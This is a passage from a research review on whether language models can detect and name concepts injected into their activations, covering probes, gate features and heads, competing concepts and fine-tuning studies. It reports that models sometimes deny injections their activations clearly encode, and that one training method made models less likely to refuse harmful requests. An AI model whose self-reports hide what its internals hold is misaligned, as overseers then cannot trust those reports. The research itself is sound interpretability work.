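Global workspace theory predicts a real threshold in people. A faint image has little effect beyond the early stages of processing until it becomes strong enough to trigger *ignition*, a sudden burst of activity that makes it available throughout the brain. Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, describes the prediction with an S-shaped curve:

$$P(\text{ignition} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(s - s_0)}}$$

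Here $s$ is the strength of the stimulus, $s_0$ is the threshold, and $\beta$ is the steepness of the change. A large $\beta$ means that a small increase in strength takes the brain from almost never igniting to almost always igniting. Rahbar cites a 2007 study by Del Cul and colleagues, which found such a curve in recordings of human brain activity, with no states between igniting and not igniting.

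To look for something similar in language models, Rahbar trained probes at every layer to detect linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. He then fitted an S-shaped curve to their accuracy:

$$f(\ell) = y_{\min} + \frac{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ell - \ell_0)}}$$

The steepness $\beta$ is the Ignition Index. The second formula resembles the first but uses the layer $\ell$ in place of the strength of the stimulus. The index therefore measures how abruptly information becomes decodable from one layer to the next, not how abruptly a model starts to report something as the signal gets stronger. The probes decode this information directly from the activations, without using any reports from the model.

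Across 12 models, the index averaged 130.0 for standard transformers and 68.7 for Mamba models, which process text without attention. When Rahbar shuffled the labels on the probe tasks, the average fell from 113.1 to 11.8, which is evidence that the index responds to linguistic information. The exact values are hard to interpret, however, because they imply a rise in accuracy too fast for probes at whole layers to measure. According to the paper's formula, the main rise takes $4.39/\beta$ layers, or about 0.03 of a layer for an index of 130. If depth instead runs from 0 to 1, as in the paper's graphs, the rise still takes less than one layer of a 24-layer model.

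Rahbar varied the strength of the input by masking a proportion of the words. He predicted that clearer inputs would produce steeper transitions, but in several models the steepness index was highest for weak or intermediate inputs. He suggests that a weak signal either gets through at one layer or fails entirely, while a strong one can build up gradually. The high values may instead occur because the curve fits poorly when the probes do little better than chance. Almost a quarter of the fits reached the maximum allowed value of 300, mostly for weak inputs.

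An S-shaped curve of reports against strength wouldn't establish ignition either. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* includes such a curve for a series of vectors running from the average hard concept to the average easy concept and beyond. Detection reached 50% slightly past the easy average. The paper calls this a threshold model, but steadily growing evidence combined with a fixed cutoff for reporting would produce the same shape, as in the table of strict and lenient reporters.

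Gemma's overall detection rate shows no sign of a jump, rising from 10.8% at a strength of 2 to about 38% at 4. If evidence were proportional to strength, this increase would imply a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%. A lower false-alarm rate would mean that evidence grew more slowly than strength, whereas the small Llama's comparisons weakly suggested that it grew faster. Averaging over many concepts could still hide sudden jumps if they happen at different strengths for different concepts.

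Graded evidence could also explain why Gemma almost always detects some concepts and never detects others, even though this split may look like an all-or-nothing process. The split could arise if the evidence varies more between concepts than between trials of the same concept. The evidence for most concepts would then be well above or well below the cutoff, and few concepts would have intermediate detection rates.

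Ignition would be easier to identify from the activations, at the injection strength where a model detects a given concept about half the time. Across trials at that strength, the internal signal should form two separate clusters, one strong and one weak, if ignition occurs, but a single cluster divided by the cutoff if the evidence is graded. None of these studies made that comparison. However, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found features in Gemma that become steadily more active as an injection gets stronger and that suppress other features that promote a "no" answer, so at least some of the evidence is graded before the model answers.

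## What happens when a weak concept competes with a strong one

When researchers weaken a single injected concept, the model mostly stops reporting anything. But a minority concept shares the activation with stronger concepts, so the model can report one of those instead. The usual scoring would count a reply as a success if it reported a detected thought and correctly named the strong concept, even if it never mentioned the weak one.

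Competition can keep a concept out of the reply even when the model has useful evidence of it. Suppose researchers add two perpendicular concept vectors and keep their combined length constant. At that full length, either concept alone would raise the model's evidence for it by three standard deviations. In a mixture, the evidence for each concept is proportional on average to its vector's length and varies independently from trial to trial. The table compares two ways of asking. The model either names a single concept, in which case it gives the one with more evidence, or chooses between the weaker concept and an absent one, in which case guessing would succeed half the time.

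| Weight of the weaker concept | Model names it when asked for one name | Model chooses it over an absent concept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 93% |
| 33% | 17% | 83% |
| 20% | 6% | 70% |
| 9% | 3% | 58% |

At a weight of 20%, the model would almost never name the weaker concept but would choose it correctly 70% of the time. A model that kept only the stronger concept would also rarely name the weaker one, but its choices would be no better than chance. Counting how often each model names the weaker concept therefore can't distinguish the two.

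Non-exhaustive searches found no experiment that injects two concepts in varying proportions and asks a model to report both. The closest is the small test on Llama-3.3-70B that joined part of one concept vector to part of another. The model rarely named either concept, although an activation reader found both. But the test didn't vary the proportions, and only one of the two parts lay in the directions the model can most easily put into words. The remaining evidence is indirect, because none of it involves two injected concepts.

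### Blended words in the input

A model that reasons in text normally picks one token at each step and takes that token's embedding as its next input. Soft Thinking instead feeds in a weighted average of the embeddings of several likely tokens, in the hope that the model will pursue several lines of reasoning at once. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) tested whether models preserve such blends. They gave maths problems to QwQ-32B, Qwen2-1.5B and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Each blend combined 15 tokens, weighted by the probabilities the model assigned them.

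Every 50 steps, the researchers ran the model once with the blend and once with only its most likely token. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of activations was 0.996 in QwQ-32B and 0.998 in Qwen2-1.5B. By the middle layers, the logit lens gave almost the same word predictions for both. The researchers conclude that pretrained models collapse a blend to a single reading within the first few layers. Their measurements don't locate the collapse that precisely, because they applied the logit lens to only five of QwQ's 64 layers, and the second of these was a quarter of the way through the model.

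Most of these blends were also close to a single token from the start, so they could not collapse much further. The entropy of the mixing weights is zero for a single token and 0.69 for an even blend of two. It averaged 0.18 in QwQ-32B and 0.10 in Qwen2-1.5B. A two-token blend with an entropy of 0.18 is about 96% one token. If the two embeddings are perpendicular and equally long, that blend has a cosine of 0.999 with its main token before any layer has processed it. The high cosines are therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a balanced blend.

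Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tried blends of 3, 10 and 15 tokens with equal weights in the two Qwen-based models. In the middle layers, the predictions from these blends also converged on those from the top token alone, which is much better evidence of collapse. The extra tokens still had some effect, since equal blends of three tokens lowered QwQ's accuracy on 500 maths problems from 97.1% to 94.0% and made its solutions about a quarter longer.

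The logit lens may also exaggerate the collapse, since it shows a model's predictions rather than everything the activation contains. A blend of "cat" and "dog" could lead to one confident prediction, such as "food", while the activation still represented both animals. A probe trained to recover the minor tokens could be used to check this, but the researchers didn't use one on the pretrained models.

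Collapse seems to come from training rather than from the architecture. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, predictions from equal blends of random tokens stayed uncertain until the last layers and then became confident. With random weights, they stayed uncertain throughout. The late drop in uncertainty developed gradually during pretraining. Small models trained from scratch to find paths through a graph using activations instead of written steps kept several possible next steps in one activation. Without those intermediate activations, the accuracy of a two-layer version fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking*, an earlier version of the study, covered only pretrained and fine-tuned models and found evidence against blending in both.

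Injected concepts might behave differently from blended words. The tokens in a blend compete for a single position in the text, and training a model to predict one next token probably encourages it to settle on one of them. Concepts like "secrecy" and "volcanoes" don't compete in this way, since a text can be about both. Researchers also usually inject concepts in the middle layers, after the layers where QwQ seems to settle on a reading.

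### An injected concept and a picture

*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested how injected concepts compete with visible objects in six models that accept images, mainly Gemma 3 27B. The researchers showed the model a picture and asked it to name the main object it saw in one word, say yes or no to whether it had received an injected thought, and name that thought in one word. The prompt explained that an injected thought was separate from the picture. The injection began just before the reply and continued while the model wrote it.

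The best setting for Gemma was layer 37 of 62, with an added vector 20% as long as the activation. If the vector is perpendicular to the activation, the concept's share is about 4%. With a plain grey image, Gemma reported an injection on 44.7% of trials. On 34.7% of trials, it also named the concept as a thought without claiming to see it. It falsely reported an injection on only three of the 972 trials without one. When the researchers asked for the first word that came to mind, rather than asking about an injected thought, the same vector produced the concept word on only 3.3% of trials.

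A picture of an unrelated object cut the detection rate to 15.3% and the rate of correct thought reports to 2.7%. Real photographs had a similar effect. The injected vector was the same size as before, so a lower injection strength can't explain the drop. But the study didn't measure how much of the activation the pictured object made up when the model answered, so it doesn't show what ratio of the two concepts produces this effect.

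As the injection got stronger, Gemma more often claimed to see the injected object instead of reporting it as a thought, even with the grey image. It never claimed this when the injection was 10% of the activation's length, but it did on 22.7% of trials at 20% and on 51% at 40%.

The researchers tested when the picture interferes by replacing the activations at its 256 tokens with those from a grey image, starting at different layers. Starting at layer 5 or 15 restored correct thought reports to about 33%, almost the rate with no picture, while starting at layer 25 or later left them between 0.7% and 2.7%. The positions where the model writes its answer must therefore take in the interfering information between layers 15 and 25, well before the injection at layer 37.

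After the late replacements, Gemma still reported the injected concept on 69–77% of trials, but wrongly described it as something it saw. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues suggest that the picture prepares the model to describe something visible, and the injection then supplies what it describes. When the real picture was left in place, Gemma usually named the real object in its one-word answer about what it saw. The one-word format may therefore have left no room for the injected concept.

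The concept appeared more often in longer descriptions. When the researchers asked for a one-sentence caption of a photograph, the injection at layer 37 put the absent object into 5% of captions at 20% of the activation's length and 42% at 40%. A vector made from pictures of the object, added to the image tokens at layer 21, put it into 87% of captions at only 20%. But when the researchers asked directly whether the object was in the photograph, the yes rate rose only from 7% to between 12% and 19%. Random vectors had a similar effect, so a direct question about a concept isn't always a more sensitive test than an open one.

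When the picture and the injected concept were of the same object, Gemma almost always reported seeing the object but reported it as a thought on only about 1% of trials. This suggests that a model may struggle to separately report a minority concept that fits its context, because it may treat the concept as part of what it's reading.

The interference depended on the layer and the model. With injections at layer 33, a picture barely changed Gemma's detection rate, but Gemma rarely reported the thought correctly with or without a picture (8–9%). In LLaVA-1.5-7B, showing an unrelated object raised correct thought reports from 6.7% to 16.0%. LLaVA had reported the injected concept as visible on almost half of the grey-image trials, so a real object may have become its answer about what was visible, leaving the concept for its answer about thoughts. But LLaVA also reported injections for 28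 of 150 pictures when nothing had been injected. Only Gemma clearly named concepts more often when asked about injected thoughts than when asked for any word, so the finding that pictures suppress thought reports rests on one model.

### Thinking about one word while writing about something else

Models can also represent a background concept without any injection. Lindsey told Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He measured the cosine between the word's concept vector and the activation at each token of the sentence. In every model, the average was higher than for other words, and higher than when he told the model not to think about the word. The cosine was much higher at some tokens than at others.

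Promising the model a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as instructing it to do so. Remarks such as "I often think about aquariums" had much less effect, so the word's presence in the prompt doesn't fully explain the result. In Opus 4.1, the concept faded to the level of unrelated words by the final layer, where it could no longer affect the output. In the older Claude 3 models, it was still present at that layer.

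A replication on 14 open models, ranging from 270 million to 235 billion parameters, found the effect in all of them and no clear trend with size. The replicators doubt that models this small monitor their own thoughts. They favour a simpler mechanism that Lindsey had proposed, in which the instruction marks the sentence as worth attention and certain attention heads respond to that mark.

Another replication, on Gemma 3 27B, shows how much the apparent strength of a background word depends on the measure. The instruction raised the cosine reliably, but by much less than cosines normally vary between unrelated words. The experimenter then gave an activation reader the activations for eight words and 16 sentences. A language model scored each of the reader's descriptions from 0 to 100 for how clearly it referred to the word.

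| Instruction to Gemma | Average score per token | Average of each sentence's best token |
|---|---|---|
| Think about the word | 54.4 | 91.4 |
| Don't think about the word | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| Word not mentioned | 0.04 | 0.2 |

At least one token in every "think" sentence produced a description that clearly referred to the word. A concept can therefore be easy for a trained reader to recover even when its cosine with one estimated vector is low.

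The background word was strongest after tokens such as "the" and "of", where it could have come next. Some of what the reader recovered may therefore have been Gemma's tendency to output the word. In 712 of 2,500 attempts, Gemma failed to copy the sentence exactly, usually because it inserted the background word, and the experimenter left those attempts out of the analysis.

These experiments show that a model can hold a background concept, but they don't test whether it can report one. Nobody asked the models which word they were thinking about, and a correct answer would have been weak evidence because the model could have taken the word from the prompt. A better test would have the model silently choose a word, copy a sentence and then name the word, while a tool that reads its activations independently records the choice.

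Gemma's ability to represent a concept does seem to be separate from its ability to report it. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked it to imagine one object while writing "This is a photo of a" followed by the name of another, its activations moved toward the imagined object. At the layers measured, from 37 to 61, the activations were closer to that object for 95–99% of concepts than when the prompt said not to think about it. Gemma can therefore represent a second object alongside a picture, even though a picture nearly eliminated its correct reports of injected objects. The comparison is imperfect because the imagined object came from the prompt and the injected one did not.

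When a model represents two things at once, the question may determine which one it reports. When Lindsey injected a concept into Claude's activations as it read a sentence, Claude could often name the concept or copy the sentence, depending on which he asked for, but he didn't ask for both in one reply.

### How to test a mixture directly

A direct test would inject two concepts at once in the form

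$$v = L(\cos\theta \; a + \sin\theta \; b)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular concept directions of length one and $L$ is the total length. The angle $\theta$ sets the proportions, and the share of $b$ in the injected vector is $\sin^2\theta$. Turning $\theta$ from 0° to 45° takes $b$ from nothing to half of the mixture without changing the length of the injection.

The model needs to be able to report each concept on its own, and the two concept vectors need to be close to perpendicular. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the cosines between pairs of Gemma's concept vectors averaged 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If the cosines follow a normal distribution, nearly three in ten pairs have a cosine beyond ±0.3, and only about one in seven has a cosine within ±0.05. The 55 concepts that Gemma detected at least 90% of the time form 1,485 pairs, so perhaps 200 would be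 suitable. The number may be lower, because the vectors of easily detected concepts tend to share a direction.

The injection's total length matters too. That study's average injection at layer 37 was about 36% as long as the activation, based on the activation lengths that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues measured at the same layer. They found that Gemma usually missed a concept injected at 10% of the activation's length. With a total of 36%, the weaker concept would fall to that level at a weight of about 22%. With a total of 20%, it would do so at 37%, leaving little of the range in which to observe competition. There isn't much room to go above 36% either, because injections at 40% and above could disrupt the format of Gemma's replies.

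The most important control is to inject the weaker concept alone, at exactly the length it has in the mixture. If Gemma names it on 20% of those trials but on only 2% when the stronger concept is present, competition accounts for most of the loss. Replacing the stronger concept with a random vector of equal length would show whether any large disturbance has the same effect. The concepts in each pair should also swap roles, so that one that is always easy to report isn't mistaken for one reported because of its larger share.

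The injection should stop before the question, or the stronger vector will make its own word appear in the answer. *Latent Introspection* avoided this by injecting only into earlier context and generating no tokens while the vector was active. The open-ended question should ask for every thought the model detects and allow more than one name. The forced-choice question should pair the weaker concept with an absent one, in both orders, and exclude default guesses such as "apple", which Lederman and Mahowald repeatedly found. The test should use several wordings because asking Gemma about the injection before asking what it detected reduced its correct thought reports from 34.7% to zero.

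The forced choice would need many trials at low weights. In the earlier example, a model would choose the correct concept 58% of the time when that concept had a 9% weight, and reliably distinguishing this from guessing takes about 280 trials.

Experiments should test whether a probe can identify the weaker concept on the same trials, using the activation at the token where the model begins its answer. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* compared a probe's accuracy with the model's own at locating an injection among nine sentences. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, the probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance. A similar gap for the weaker concept would show that the information was present when the model began its answer but the model didn't use it. Experiments should also test the probe on a version of the network with random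 weights, because in that study the probe was right 37.2% of the time before the model had any training, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels.

The results would help decide between the three views. If models have limited access to their concepts, forced-choice accuracy should fall gradually as the weaker concept's share shrinks, and the names the model still gives should mostly be right. If models detect only a disturbance, they should detect every mixture about equally often but choose between concepts at close to chance. If location matters most, the model should sometimes choose the concept with the smaller share when that concept has a larger part in J-space. If accuracy fell suddenly to chance at some proportion while the probe still found the weaker concept, that would suggest that the model had settled on one concept even though its activations held both.

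## Whether an unreported concept is lost or held back

When a model denies that a concept was injected but a probe can detect it, the information may never have reached the part of the network that produces the answer. It may also have reached that part but been outweighed by later processing. In the second case the concept is held back, though the term does not imply intention. Researchers might recover a held-back concept by rewording the question or training the model a little. If the information never reached the part that produces the answer, they will need a probe or some other outside tool.

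### Asking Qwen about an earlier injection

In *Latent Introspection*, the researchers tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 64 layers. They injected a vector for one of nine concepts into layers 21 to 42 while the model processed an opening message and a fixed reply. They then removed the vector and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. The only remaining information about the injection was in the intermediate results that the model had stored for each token it had already read.

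The researchers also started the model's answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that it would continue with "yes". This method detects changes too small to notice in a sample of replies. With a plain prompt, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so a sample of 100 replies after injections would probably have contained no "yes".

Next, the researchers added a document to the prompt. It explained how information from earlier tokens can reach later ones and included the abstract of Lindsey's study. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one.

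These figures give a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 0.13 for the plain prompt and 2.15 with the document. If the document had only made the model more likely to say "yes" whether or not a concept was injected, $d'$ would have stayed at 0.13, and the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 0.8% would have been about 1.1%. The $d'$ values are rough because the formula assumes rates of yes-or-no decisions, and the figures here are average probabilities. An average of 39.9% could mean that "yes" was moderately likely for every concept or nearly certain for a few. But even if one concept had accounted for the whole 0.3% under the plain prompt, a general shift toward "yes" as large as the one seen without an injection would have raised the average to only about 1%.

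In the control tests, injections barely changed the answers to factual questions with obvious answers, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on the answer to the question about injections. But injections shifted the answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several conditions, those answers shifted more than the answer about the injection. Some of the rise to 39.9% may therefore reflect the model's uncertainty about an unfamiliar question.

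The effect also depended on the prompt, for reasons nobody has explained. The researchers tried 24 prompts, combining four descriptions of the experiment with one of five documents or none. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates with and without an injection and is 50% by chance. A vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" reached 68% with no document. That question did best, at 84%, with meaningless filler text as long as the explanatory document. A prompt that wrongly said the researchers had altered the model's weights worked about as well as the accurate description.

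The same document had opposite effects on two larger models, raising Qwen2.5-72B's score to 88.6% and lowering Llama-3.3-70B's from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is below chance. A denial under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. The vague question's success is less informative about introspection, because a model could answer from the concept's ordinary influence on its processing without detecting that anything had happened to it. Such an answer might be enough for someone who only wants to know which concept is present.

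### A signal that fades near the output

The researchers applied the logit lens at each layer to see where the information went. The injection ended at layer 42, but the predictions didn't begin to favour "yes" until about layer 48. The gap between trials with and without an injection was widest at layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100%. It then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The two larger models showed a similar drop, and *Latent Introspection* notes that Lederman and Mahowald saw late suppression in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

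This looks as if a report forms in earlier layers and the last layers suppress it, but the logit lens can't establish that, because the last layers normally change predictions a great deal. They may specifically suppress claims about internal states, or they may only add the model's strong general tendency to answer "no" to odd questions. The researchers suggest that post-training, pretraining or the unfamiliarity of the question could be responsible, but they don't test these possibilities directly.

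Information about which concept was injected followed the same pattern. The researchers showed the model a numbered list of the nine concepts, in several orders, and recorded the probability it assigned to each number. They summarised the results as *mutual information*, which measures how much the model's choice reveals about the injected concept. With nine equally likely concepts, perfect identification would give $\log_2(9) \approx 3.17$ bits, and guessing would give none. The best result was 1.66 bits, about 52% of the maximum. Knowing only which of three equal groups the concept belonged to would give slightly less, 1.58 bits.

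That result came from layer 62, under the best of the 24 prompts, so it overstates what a typical prompt would reveal. With the accurate description of the experiment, adding the explanatory document raised mutual information from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, so the document improved identification as well as detection. Results also varied widely between concepts. At the best setting, the model picked "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but it never picked "cats" or "bread". The information about those two concepts may have been lost, at least in any form the logit lens can read.

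Across the 24 prompts, detection and identification tended to improve together, with a correlation of 0.68. But detection was at chance under the prompt that yielded the most information about the concept's identity, so a model can carry usable information about which concept is present even when it can't report whether one was injected. In the two larger models, the correlation between detection and identification was weak and not statistically significant.

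### How Gemma arrives at a "no"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced part of the process that produces a denial in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers analysed the model's feed-forward networks, the part of each layer that processes each token on its own. They used *transcoders*, separately trained networks that approximate a feed-forward network's computation as the combined effect of many features. They injected concepts at layer 37 of 62 and studied the features at the last token before the reply.

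The researchers selected the 200 features that pushed the answer most strongly toward "No". Many of these *gate* features were most active without an injection and became less active as the injection got stronger. When the researchers reset the gates to their no-injection values on injection trials, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied gate values from injection trials into trials without an injection, Gemma claimed to detect one up to 25.1% of the time. Changing the 200 features that pushed most strongly toward "Yes" had almost no effect. Reporting an injection therefore seems to depend mostly on weakening a default "No".

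The features that reduce the gates' activity, which the paper calls *evidence carriers*, are most common in the layers just after the injection. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each becomes more active as the injection gets stronger in the direction it responds to. Some respond to a specific subject, such as geological terms for the concept "granite", while others respond to interjections or informal changes of topic. When the researchers removed the carriers for the most influential gate, its activity roughly doubled. Removing just the highest-ranked carriers reduced detection only modestly, because each one contributes little.

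On this account, Gemma misses a concept when the concept's carriers don't turn the gates down far enough. The most influential gate tended to stay more active for concepts that Gemma rarely detected, but the correlation between its activity and detection was only −0.23, so this gate alone explains about 5% of the variation in detection. Other gates or losses earlier in the process must account for most of the variation.

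The gates affected naming much less than detection. In the forced-identification test, where the reply already claims a detection, Gemma named the right concept on 57.7% of trials, and on 46.2% after the researchers returned the gates to their no-injection values. The information needed to name the concept is therefore often available when the gates produce a "no", although the injected vector was still active and may have supplied the word.

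A minority concept would presumably activate the same carriers more weakly. The gates might then stay active enough to produce a "no", even if the carriers still held some evidence of the concept. Weakening Gemma's trained tendency to refuse requests also made it report injections more often, though with some false alarms. This suggests that training causes part of its failure to report them.

*Latent Introspection* suggests that these gates could be a counterpart to the fading signal in Qwen, but doesn't test this. The depths don't match exactly, since Gemma's gates begin around layer 45 of 62, whereas Qwen's signal peaks near layer 60 of 64 and fades only at the very end.

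### Gate heads and router heads

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, from September 2026, looked for a similar process in attention heads. The researchers showed three smaller models ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of the words or at none. The model had to answer with that word's label or "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't use its own words as a clue. Averaged over six kinds of labels, the models found the right word on 44% to 66% of trials with an injection.

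The study identified 32 *gate heads* in the middle layers of each model (about 3–4% of its heads) that influence whether the model reports a position at all. One or two *router heads* in a later layer influence which position it reports. In trials with an injection, the researchers replaced the outputs of one or both groups to see how they interact. The table gives the percentage of those trials in which the model wrongly answered "none".

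| Change to the heads' outputs | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Router heads set to no-injection values | 49.3% | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| Gate heads set to no-injection values, router heads supplied with a position | 76.3% | 53.9% | 73.7% |
| Both set to no-injection values | 83.4% | 61.4% | 79.4% |

When the researchers reset the gate heads, the models answered "none" on most trials, although the router heads were still supplying a position. The researchers also combined the gate outputs from an injection at one word with the router outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router's word on 38–40% of trials and the gate's word on only 3–5%. So a model can have the location of an injection in a form it normally uses to answer and still report nothing.

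This shows that the gate heads can block a report, but not that they cause most ordinary misses. Some evidence suggests they do. When the heads were left unchanged, middle-layer activations differed between trials where the model answered "none" and trials where it gave a position. The difference appeared before the layer at which the location became clearly visible at the final token.

The two accounts of gating are similar but involve different parts of the network. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that removing the output of whole attention layers hardly affected detection in Gemma 3 27B, whereas the later study found large effects from a few dozen heads in other models. This may be because the tasks differed. In the first study, the injection was also present at the token where the model began its answer, so attention didn't need to carry the information there. In the later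 study, the injection was at an earlier word, so only attention could carry the information to the answer. The later study didn't examine feed-forward networks, so its gate heads might feed into features like those in the first study.

It also offers an explanation for why models locate some injected concepts badly. An attention head compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each earlier token to determine how much to take from each, then combines those tokens' *values*. An injection changes both keys and values. Compared with concepts that the models located badly, those they located well changed the keys only 1.08 to 1.22 times as much, but the queries picked up these changes 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. The changes in values differed about as little in size, but their alignment with the head's attention was up to 3.85 times as strong.

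Much of the information about a poorly aligned concept is therefore lost before the gate can act on it, even if the concept makes up as much of the activation as another that the model reports. This may also explain why random vectors failed. At the same lengths, the models located them 0.8%, 6.7% and 0% of the time, and reported a position about as often as without an injection. The researchers take this as evidence that the mechanism responds to concepts and not to any large disturbance. But the comparison favours the concepts, because the researchers kept the 300 that worked best from each model's English vocabulary and applied no such selection to the random vectors.

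None of this work tested concepts that make up only a small share of an activation. The added vectors were three, five or six times as long as the original activation. If they were perpendicular to it, they made up between 90% and 97% of the resulting activation. Even the weakest strength the researchers tried when choosing these settings would have made the concept half of the activation.

### Reports at chance despite a clear internal trace

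Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no sign that eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters could report changes to their activations. The models received ordinary benchmark questions, and on some trials Ferrara altered their activations at layer 16, for example by rescaling them or replacing them with others. The models then had to say whether their computation had changed. On the remaining trials, known as shams, the question was the same but Ferrara left the activations unaltered.

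The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a trial with an alteration gets a higher detection score than one without, counting ties as half. Chance is 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of trials from only two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the reports scored 0.5007, and the analysis could rule out an advantage over chance of more than about 0.0015. A smaller test of all eight models, with 508 pairs in total, also found no overall advantage, but its estimates for individual models were too noisy to be very informative.

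Linear probes trained on layer 16 activations distinguished altered from unaltered trials with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. Probes at layers 20 and 24 made no errors on 48 test examples in either model. Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the verbal report.

The probes used the average of the activations over all the tokens in the prompt. They therefore show that the trace was somewhere in the network's record of the prompt, but not that it had reached the final token, where the answer begins. If attention heads failed to bring it there, the information was lost, in the sense that it was never available to the process that produces the report.

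The models' answers may also have failed to reflect some of their internal evidence. Qwen answered that nothing had changed on every trial that Ferrara could score, and a model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 0.5, however much its internal evidence varies. Ferrara had the models always produce their most probable token. With this rule, the Qwen model in *Latent Introspection* would have answered "no" whenever "no" was more likely than "yes", even if the probability of "yes" had risen from 1% to 45%.

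Qwen also had to state its confidence, which was lower after an alteration and distinguished altered from unaltered trials with an AUROC of 0.647. So some information about the alteration affected the model's output without changing its answer. That information may not have been introspective, because a disturbance that makes a model less certain in general would also lower its stated confidence.

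The study was also a hard test because the alterations didn't represent any concept, so the models had nothing to name, and because no prompt explained how a model might detect them. The result is strong evidence that these two models don't reliably answer a plain question about whether something has changed, but much weaker evidence about whether a better prompt would get a model to report a meaningful concept.

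### Training models to report injections

Training can teach a model to report alterations to its activations that it previously did not report. Ferrara fine-tuned the same Qwen model, which had always answered "no", on 400 examples with an alteration and 400 without. In each altered example, a random vector replaced the activation at the first three tokens. The fine-tuned model then identified all 100 alterations that used new random vectors and raised no false alarms on 100 unaltered trials. However, the test used the same layer and token positions as the training.

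Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to name injected concepts as well. Each injection affected only the last token of the prompt, at layer 20 of 32, so the model had to carry that information forward while it wrote its answer. The training used 40 concepts, and the test included 20 others. Before training, the model usually replied that it could not detect thoughts. It succeeded on one of 240 trials with an injection and claimed a detection on four of 60 trials without one.

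After training, the model detected 19 of the 20 new concepts at every strength tested, but it named them correctly less often as the injection got stronger.

| Strength | Detected | Detected and correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95% | 85% |
| 60 | 95% | 75% |
| 80 | 95% | 65% |
| 100 | 95% | 55% |

Each step down is two concepts out of 20, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the decline is steady. Strong injections often made the model repeat itself or write garbled text. It also sometimes named a training concept instead, such as "lie" for "origami", much as the untrained Qwen model defaulted to "apple".

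The trained model raised no false alarms in 60 control trials. If those trials were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 6%. But a control trial has no injection, so its assigned concept makes no difference, and the 60 trials may have repeated a handful of prompts. In that case, the true rate could be even higher.

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa extended this approach to more models. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, their best results on new concepts were 95.5% for detection and 71.2% for identification, again with no false alarms. Training also made their models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

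*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* trained three Llama models on the sentence-finding task of Hahami and colleagues, with ten sentences. The table gives their average accuracy over a range of layers and strengths, before and after training. It also covers a second task, choosing the stronger of two injections, which the models were not trained on.

| Model | Finding the sentence (chance 10%) | Choosing the stronger injection (chance 50%) |
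|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% to 60.6% | 30.2% to 47.8% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% to 34.7% | 41.6% to 42.5% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% to 28.3% | 44.1% to 48.1% |

Training the smallest model to name the concept as well raised its average on the second task from 30.2% to 52.2%. This is about chance, since a model that always chose the first sentence would have scored 50%. The paper presents the change as a gain of 22 points on a new task, but the original below-chance score suggests a systematic error that training removed. Some real transfer may have occurred at particular settings, since the model's best accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%.

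### Whether training reveals an ability or creates one

A high score after training doesn't show that the model could have made the same reports before. Fine-tuning changes the network and could create a new detector that reads the activations much as a probe does.

The best evidence that models can already detect injected concepts comes from the experiment that changed the model least. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the researchers trained a single vector on 400 concepts and added it to the output of one feed-forward network in Gemma, whether or not a concept was injected. On 100 new concepts, the detection rate rose by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and correctly naming the concept rose by 54.7 points, with no false alarms. Because the vector was the same on every trial, it could not indicate which trials had an injection. Gemma must have computed that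 evidence itself, although the vector may have changed how later layers processed it.

It is harder to tell whether the vector only relaxed Gemma's criterion. On the usual assumptions, a gain of 74.7 points would require relaxing it by at least 2.3 standard deviations. For false alarms to stay below 1% afterwards, the original criterion would have to allow only about two false alarms in a million. A language model could have a criterion that strict, because it can assign extremely low probabilities to an answer. If Gemma did, it already had strong evidence of many injections that it denied. If not, the vector must have made the evidence clearer. The paper concludes that the vector mainly produces a more assertive style of reporting when there is something to report.

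Training without any injections can have a similar but smaller effect. The same researchers took the last OLMo version that couldn't yet detect injections and fine-tuned it on 5,000 ordinary pairs of better and worse replies. Afterwards, its detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 14.4 percentage points. The difference vanished when they shuffled which reply counted as better, and training the model only to imitate the better replies didn't produce it. These pairs can't have taught the model what an injection looks like, so it must have used information that was already available.

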